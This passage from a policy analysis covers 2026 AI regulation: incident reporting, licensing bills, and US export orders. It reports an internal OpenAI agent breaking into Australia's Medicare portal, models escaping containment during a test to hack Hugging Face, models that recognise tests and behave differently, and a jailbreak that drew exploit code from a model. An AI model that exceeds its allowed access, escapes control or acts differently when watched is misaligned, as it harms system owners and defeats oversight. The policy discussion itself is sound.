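These are allegations, and the 80 incidents may include many that no sensible reporting law would cover. But the state had to use its general investigative powers to look for them, because SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a developer.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's hacks after the office judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

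It is unclear which incidents the Act requires developers to report. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacks at all, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This uncertainty would make it hard for companies to comply, and would give an excuse to any that didn't want to.

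### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

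The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

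The email came nearly twelve weeks after the breach. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and about four more to report it. The company says it delayed the report because it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

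The dates below help show whether any existing duty would have required earlier notice. They assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and that each notice period began that day.

| Duty | Would it have applied? | Deadline if it had | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | 15 August | New York |
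| EU code of practice | Disputed | 17 August | The AI Office in Brussels |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's amendment | Probably | 27 August, if the deadline stayed the same | California |

SB 53's reporting requirement did not apply because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The published documents also don't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI.

Even if a reporting duty had applied, Australia would not have had a warning in June, because the company hadn't yet noticed the incident. At best, the warning would have come two to four weeks sooner. None of these duties requires the developer to tell the victim. SB 53 lets California pass an incident report to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Ordinary data-breach law doesn't help much either, because it usually puts the duty on the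 organisation that holds the data, which here was Services Australia, and it didn't know about the incident.

A rule designed for this case would require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system within a few days of discovery, even if no one was harmed. It would also require developers to monitor their agents as they run, which could have shortened the eight weeks. OpenAI's proposed amendment includes monitoring but, as reported, nothing about notifying victims.

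The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. An earlier email would have gone to the same inbox, so a reporting law also needs someone receiving reports who can recognise an urgent one. Australia's government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

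### Reports on compute and automated research

Incident reports describe the past. Other proposals would give governments regular information about what developers are working on.

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to publish monthly accounts of how much compute they use for reducing risks, for research and development, and for serving customers. These accounts would be subject to independent verification. The bill would also cap some uses of compute. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists Bonta among the bill's sponsors. The legislature has yet to consider the bill.

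At present, outsiders estimate such figures from financial documents and leaks. The monthly accounts could also avoid the difficulty of measuring FLOP, because a company can divide its GPU-hours into shares without knowing how efficiently each chip ran. Their weak point is that some work fits more than one category. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces risk, but it also makes a better product, and a company under pressure to look responsible would have a strong incentive to count the whole run as safety work. A verifier could use scheduling records to confirm that the run took a million GPU-hours, but would have no objective way to classify it. The reports would be more useful for spotting big changes, such as a company moving half its chips from serving customers to research.

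One reason to watch for such a shift is the use of AI to do AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of this work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined their argument and found that evidence supported the trend towards automation but that its effects were much less certain. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that capabilities had begun to improve faster with its recent Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

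IFP takes this disagreement as a reason for disclosure, since policymakers cannot judge the risk from open letters and companies' private studies. It recommends that companies voluntarily share information on automation, and that Congress require incident reports, whistleblower protections and transparency about how companies manage the risks. Its case holds even if the risk is small. If automated research is harmless, the government will have spent a little money to find that out, and if it isn't, officials will have had some warning before they need to act. This seems right, but the warning is of little use unless someone has the power to act on it.

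### Paperwork, trade secrets and reports nobody can check

The complaint about paperwork is weak for rules that start at 10²⁶ FLOP. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated that all the companies together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on them. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or at most 1% of the cost of renting the computing power for one training run of that size. This excludes the safety testing that a company reports on, which could cost far more. SB 53's short report for lower-revenue developers mostly repeats what a company would put on a product page, and the law accepts a model's ordinary documentation if it contains the required items. The complaint is stronger for the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, where a small company can have to document a model that cost it $200,000 to train.

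Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because the details most useful to a regulator are often useful to a competitor too. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state confidentially and are exempt from its public records law. This protects the companies well enough, but nobody outside government can check the reports the way the Midas Project checked the published framework.

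The remaining objection is that a company can write whatever it likes in its disclosures. An analysis for the California Legislature acknowledged that SB 53 sets no particular standards for them. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To enforce this, however, the state would first have to discover that a statement was false.

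The government might learn of a problem from an employee. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority. But it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who reported a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

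The alternatives to trusting the company are cloud records, independent verification of the kind in Becker's bill, and an authority with the power and staff to investigate. The EU has the power to investigate. In the United States, IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. That would pay for much more than reading reports, but it is many times what the Commerce Department expected companies to spend writing them.

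## Licensing: requiring permission before training or release

A developer that needs a licence cannot legally proceed until the authority approves, and it usually has to supply the evidence that it meets the standard. With an ordinary prohibition, the government has to show that somebody broke a rule.

A power to block dangerous models is often called licensing too, but it is weaker than a licence requirement because a model goes ahead unless the government acts. The difference is greatest when the evidence is poor. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, a strict licensing authority must refuse it, but a government that has to prove danger must allow it. Evidence about frontier models is often poor, so outcomes may depend more often on who has the burden of proof than on the safety standard.

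### What a government could license

A licence can apply to the developer, the training run, the release or the data centre.

A licence for developers would resemble a banking licence. A company would show that it has competent staff, good security and a workable emergency plan, and could then train models without seeking permission for each one. There are few frontier developers, so an agency could examine each one thoroughly, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

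A developer would need a training licence before starting a large run. An official could then inspect the plan, the security and the amount of compute, but couldn't test the model's capabilities because the model wouldn't have been trained yet.

A release licence lets evaluators test the actual model, though by then the company may have used it internally for months. The authority also has to be stricter about open weights than about API access, because permission to publish weights is effectively permanent.

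A data-centre licence would cover whoever operates the building. The authority could require record-keeping as a condition, but it would still need some other way to learn which customer was training what.

### How other industries divide approval

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. They start with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds and often thousands of patients, so a drug with unexpected effects harms few people. The company then applies to sell the drug, and the FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months and a priority one within six.

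Until 1962, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the review period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then changed the law so that a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

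Aircraft need several approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. Significant changes to an approved design need approval too.

Nuclear reactors traditionally needed a construction permit and later an operating licence, so builders risked finishing a plant they couldn't run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has offered a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. The builder must then show that the finished plant meets criteria written into the licence.

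Several of these stages would suit AI. A training permit corresponds to a construction permit and has the same problem as Shoreham, since a developer could spend $100 million or more on a training run and then fail to get permission to release the model. One remedy, suggested by the combined licence, is to agree on the tests and pass marks before training. This works for foreseeable dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but much less well for unexpected capabilities.

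Regulators could require a staged release modelled on drug trials, with a model going first to a few vetted users, then to the public through an API, and only then out as open weights. The comparison is imperfect because some users may try to hurt other people with the model, which patients in a drug trial don't do with the drug. A model that behaves well with a thousand vetted users may still help a criminal who later gets access to it.

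The production and airworthiness certificates have little use here, since every copy of a model is identical. Approval of design changes is much more relevant. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and remove old restrictions, and a licensing law would have to say which of these changes require a new application. If all of them do, the agency will receive more applications than it can review, but if none do, a developer can get a weak version approved and improve it afterwards.

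### The 2023 proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" starts from three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly to others. The paper proposes that governments develop safety standards with outside experts and require developers to register and report. An authority could enforce the standards by punishing violations afterwards or by requiring a licence for wide deployment and possibly for development. The paper recommends reserving licences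 for the riskiest activities.

Their initial standards were risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring after release. California and the EU now require some of these measures by law, but not a licence.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a licence in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have barred developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill's text on congress.wiki also required officials to use the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements to Congress. The restriction on sales would therefore have begun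 before officials had gathered this evidence about what a permanent licence should require.

### The bills of late 2026

After the summer's hacking incidents, several members of Congress proposed stronger laws. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

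By December there were three main bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer must wait for approval.

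Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organisations, called independent verification organisations, would do the testing. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to make them compulsory (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

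The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Jacobs described the emergency power as a targeted one for "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

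Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bill led by the Republican Jay Obernolte, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version combined national standards with independent audits and duties that grew with the developer's size. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

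Anthropic had been circulating a fourth text, which Politico published in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and met the damage or casualty thresholds in California's SB 53. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

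| | MONITOR | SAFE draft | Revised FRONTIER | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a decision | A planned release | Planned internal or external deployment | The government's choice to block | The government's petition to a court |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who decides | The new regulator | Commerce Secretary | The government | A federal court |
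| If the government does nothing | No release | The model must still meet the standards | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Internal use | No approval needed | Testing comes first | No approval needed | A court could block it |

The published comparisons give few deadlines. Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for a decision under MONITOR or FRONTIER. Under SAFE, the emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, after which the speed depends on the department and the court.

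Two incidents from the summer show why it matters which stage a licence covers. OpenAI was already using the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal internally but had not released it. MONITOR's approval requirement therefore would not have covered the agent, whereas SAFE's evaluators would have tested it before the company used it. The models that hacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so even a rule requiring testing before internal use might have come too late. To prevent that hack, a licence would have had to cover the testing itself and set conditions on containment. Neither incident would have come close to the level of damage that Anthropic's draft requires for a court order, although Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and some on containment failures.

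Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, took a position close to SAFE's in a September letter to the Senate, which Consumer Reports and Common Cause also signed. The group asked for government standards and mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

None of these texts is likely to become law soon in its present form. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster, and 11 to override a presidential veto. SAFE's only Republican sponsor, Maloy, sits in the House.

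### Is the harm irreversible?

The case for licensing depends on three premises: a frontier model could do irreversible harm, tests can detect the danger beforehand, and an agency can judge the tests in time. If any of these is false, a licence will delay useful models without preventing much harm.

A simple calculation shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, *q* the chance that a review would detect and prevent it, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of the review, including delays to harmless models. On average, the review is worthwhile if

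*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a review costs $1 billion and would catch 30% of dangerous models. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review pays for itself when *p*, the chance that the model would cause one, is above 1 in 300. If the review catches only 3%, *p* has to be above 1 in 30. If the worst harm is $1 billion, the review is never worth its cost. People who think the worst outcome is an expensive cyberattack and people who think it is human extinction can therefore disagree about licensing even if they agree about how good the tests are.

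Those who doubt the first premise point out that most harm from AI so far has been recoverable. A company can withdraw an API model, repair its safeguards and compensate the victims, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Delaying a new model can also lead to deaths if it holds back medical research, or leave security flaws in software that the model could have helped to fix.

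This is a good argument for not requiring licences for ordinary models. It is weaker for models with open weights, and for harm so large that the company could not pay for it. A firm worth $100 billion would lose little more in a $10 trillion catastrophe than in one just large enough to bankrupt it.

Anthropic's draft bill raised the same disagreement. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, compared the proposed court procedure to how governments handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said courts should act quickly, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that those are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He added that even workplace-safety law lets the government get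 a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer.

The draft's instructions to the court make its position harder to defend. According to Hashim, the judge must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public (*C* in the formula). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use (*H*).

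### Can tests find the danger?

The second premise is currently the weakest of the three. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. It argued that the proposal, though written as a list of duties, was a sequence whose later steps depended on work nobody had done. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports licensed private verifiers but agrees that evaluators can't yet say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe.

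Tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot rule one out. If a model fails to design a dangerous virus, the evaluators learn only that it did not do so with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Later users may find better instructions or retrain the model. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 found was becoming more common.

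A law that required proof of safety would therefore in effect ban new frontier models, while one that required only that models pass a set of tests would allow some dangerous models to be approved.

A more workable licence would combine tests with evidence about precautions. The developer would have to show that it protects the weights, monitors what the model does and can withdraw it. Worse test results would require stricter precautions. An inspector can check a security system even when nobody fully understands the model it protects. The precautions would limit the harm from some of the dangerous models that the tests missed.

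Supporters of licensing also reply that demand for tests would produce better ones. The Washington Examiner article argues that licensing verifiers would draw money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which work with whatever access the companies grant them. Medicine offers some support for this view, because many of the modern rules for drug trials developed after the law required evidence. But drug regulators could build on existing statistical methods, and the drug did not change while they were studying it.

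Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait SAFE's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But an agency could use that time to develop the missing tests and recruit people to run them. If the duties began immediately, the evaluators would have to use today's tests, and developers might learn to pass those instead of making their models safer. The emergency power makes the wait more tolerable, provided someone can recognise an emergency without the rest of the system in place.

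### Can an agency judge in time?

A government that wants to judge frontier models has to compete for staff with the developers, who usually pay much more. Epoch AI counted 12 companies above the EU's upper threshold, and putting ten evaluators in each would take 120 people. That is a tiny staff for a regulator, but a large share of a field whose best independent work comes from a few small groups.

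MONITOR and FRONTIER try to avoid the shortage by using private verifiers. This helps only if there are enough competent verifiers to license. If developers can choose their verifier, verifiers also have an incentive to please them. Anthropic's draft would let the developer pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have that incentive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would not give the Commerce Department the power to respond by setting standards for evaluators.

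The regulator could reduce this pressure by licensing the verifiers, assigning one to each developer and paying them from a levy on the industry. It could also retest a sample of models itself and remove any verifier that repeatedly missed problems.

The FAA relied too much on the industry's experts when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX. It delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software behind two crashes that killed 346 people. Even when it delegated, the agency needed its own experts who knew which questions to ask. SAFE avoids this conflict of interest by keeping the testing inside government, though evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook. American bank regulators, who station examiners at the largest banks, rotate the lead examiners partly for that reason.

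Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for medicines. If a frontier model had to wait ten months, as a standard drug application may, the review would outlast the lead that closed models now have over open-weight ones in cyber capability. By the time the agency approved an American model, anyone might be able to download a similar one from a developer outside its jurisdiction. Reviewers could work faster if they had access during training, as SAFE's evaluators would from inside the company. The law could also set a short deadline and allow limited release to vetted users in the meantime. But if approval became automatic when the deadline passed, as it did for new drugs before 1962, a model could be released simply because the agency had run out of time.

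### Capture and abuse

Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, argued in response to the 2023 proposal that licensing would concentrate power over AI in a few organisations and probably make society less safe. Altman's testimony adds to the suspicion that licensing favours established companies, because his own company could easily have afforded the licence he was asking for.

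How much a licence requirement hurts newcomers depends on the compute threshold. Renting the chips for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP already costs $100 million or more, so an application costing a few million would add little to what a newcomer must spend. At 10²³ FLOP, the same application could cost many times as much as the training, and universities and small companies would have good reason to complain. A long or unpredictable review could hurt newcomers even at the higher threshold, because an established company has other products to sell while it waits and a start-up may not.

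Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening it, which critics miss when they expect every large company to lobby for a licence. Anthropic's draft did little to keep competitors out, but it would have made models harder to block and left the agency unable to tighten its rules.

Anthropic had some reason to worry about the government. Hashim, who severely criticised the draft, describes it as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". An official who can refuse a licence can also threaten to refuse one, for instance because the company's executives supported an opposing candidate or its chatbot criticised the president. Such a motive is easier to hide when the decision depends on a more technical judgement.

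Written standards, published reasons and a right of appeal would make this kind of abuse harder. Mowshowitz also takes the risk seriously, but wants the government to be able to stop a model first and defend its decision in court soon afterwards. American courts already do something similar in emergencies. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. If the power to block a model worked the same way, the government could act within hours but would have to show its evidence to a judge within two weeks.

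## Permission without a licensing law: US reviews and export orders in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw its most capable models within hours, without first showing a judge any evidence. Congress had passed no licensing law, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order on frontier AI stating that it did not create a licensing requirement.

### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

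Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, is mainly about hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to get it early. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days of access, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

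Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often treated it as a wait before public release. The order does not define those partners or limit how long they can have a model before everyone else. If the developer agreed, a model might never reach the public.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. But this limits only what agencies can do under that section. A later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

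### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

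Anthropic received the government's response at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, as recorded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

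Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, while the government has not published its evidence.

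Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the jailbreak alone seems a weak reason for an emergency order, though officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish.

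Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for testing. A licensing authority might have imposed similar conditions, but before release.

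### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

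The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

A more basic problem is that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

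The department could reply that users can distil a model from its answers alone. That argument would probably fail, according to the Harvard essay. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. Commerce has a stronger case when it comes to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them access probably does release the technology.

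A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

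OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. The restriction lasted 13 days, until the broad release on 9 July, reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

### The August framework and the December deadlines

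The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to leading companies, but did not publish it. The order classifies the capability threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare.

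Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told the companies that it might be extended to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal.

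The Chinese companies that make many of the best open models were never likely to join a voluntary American scheme. Even so, leaving out open weights seems a mistake, because a check before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall afterwards.

The administration has since obtained separate pledges from six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), which signed an accord without deadlines in September. In early December they agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

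The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined any models.

### The dispute over "voluntary"

The four measures differ a good deal in legal force.

| Measure | Could the company lawfully refuse? | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the executive order | Yes | Up to 30 days' government access before trusted partners get the model |
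| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not unless a court overturned it | Both models withdrawn, Fable 5 for 18 days |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Yes | Limited preview for 13 days |
| Pledge to hire auditors | Yes | None |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that such steps together amount to licensing, though none would alone. On this view, what happened to Anthropic was a warning to everyone else, and OpenAI accepted limits two weeks later because it understood the warning. The article's author, Adam Conner, uses the same description in Lawfare. The journalist Timothy B. Lee independently reached a similar view in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), where he took the GPT-5.6 restrictions as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry.

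Officials have given this reading some support. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models' distribution.

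The administration describes the executive order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were similar to those of Mythos, and that this did not signal a more forceful approach in general. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that OpenAI felt free to refuse the government's request.

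*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* gives a legal reason for the order's use of the word "voluntary". The order invokes no statute that would support a mandatory licence, so courts would have quickly blocked one. This is a good reason to think the order did not create a licensing regime in law, but it is much weaker evidence about how companies behave. An administration that lacks the power to require permission has more reason to rely on informal pressure, and a company that would probably win in court may still prefer a two-week delay to a lawsuit.

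The same article gives another reason companies cooperate, which weakens the think tank's case a little. Large developers help design the framework and may gain privileged status from it. OpenAI had also begun showing GPT-5.6 to the government before the action against Anthropic, so fear of an export order can't explain all of its cooperation, though that fear could explain why the company accepted the limit on customers.

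The Fable 5 order was a real licence requirement for foreign users while it lasted. "De facto licensing" describes the rest of the arrangement less well, because a developer could ignore the framework and release a model without breaking the law. The government has something closer to a power to block models. The legal limits of that power are uncertain, but the threat of its use is enough that companies ask before releasing a model.

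### Fast decisions without an appeal

Agencies can evidently act quickly when they want to. Commerce issued its order three days after the models came out and withdrew it 18 days later. Part of the speed came from skipping checks, since "is informed" letters, Kessler said, don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications require.

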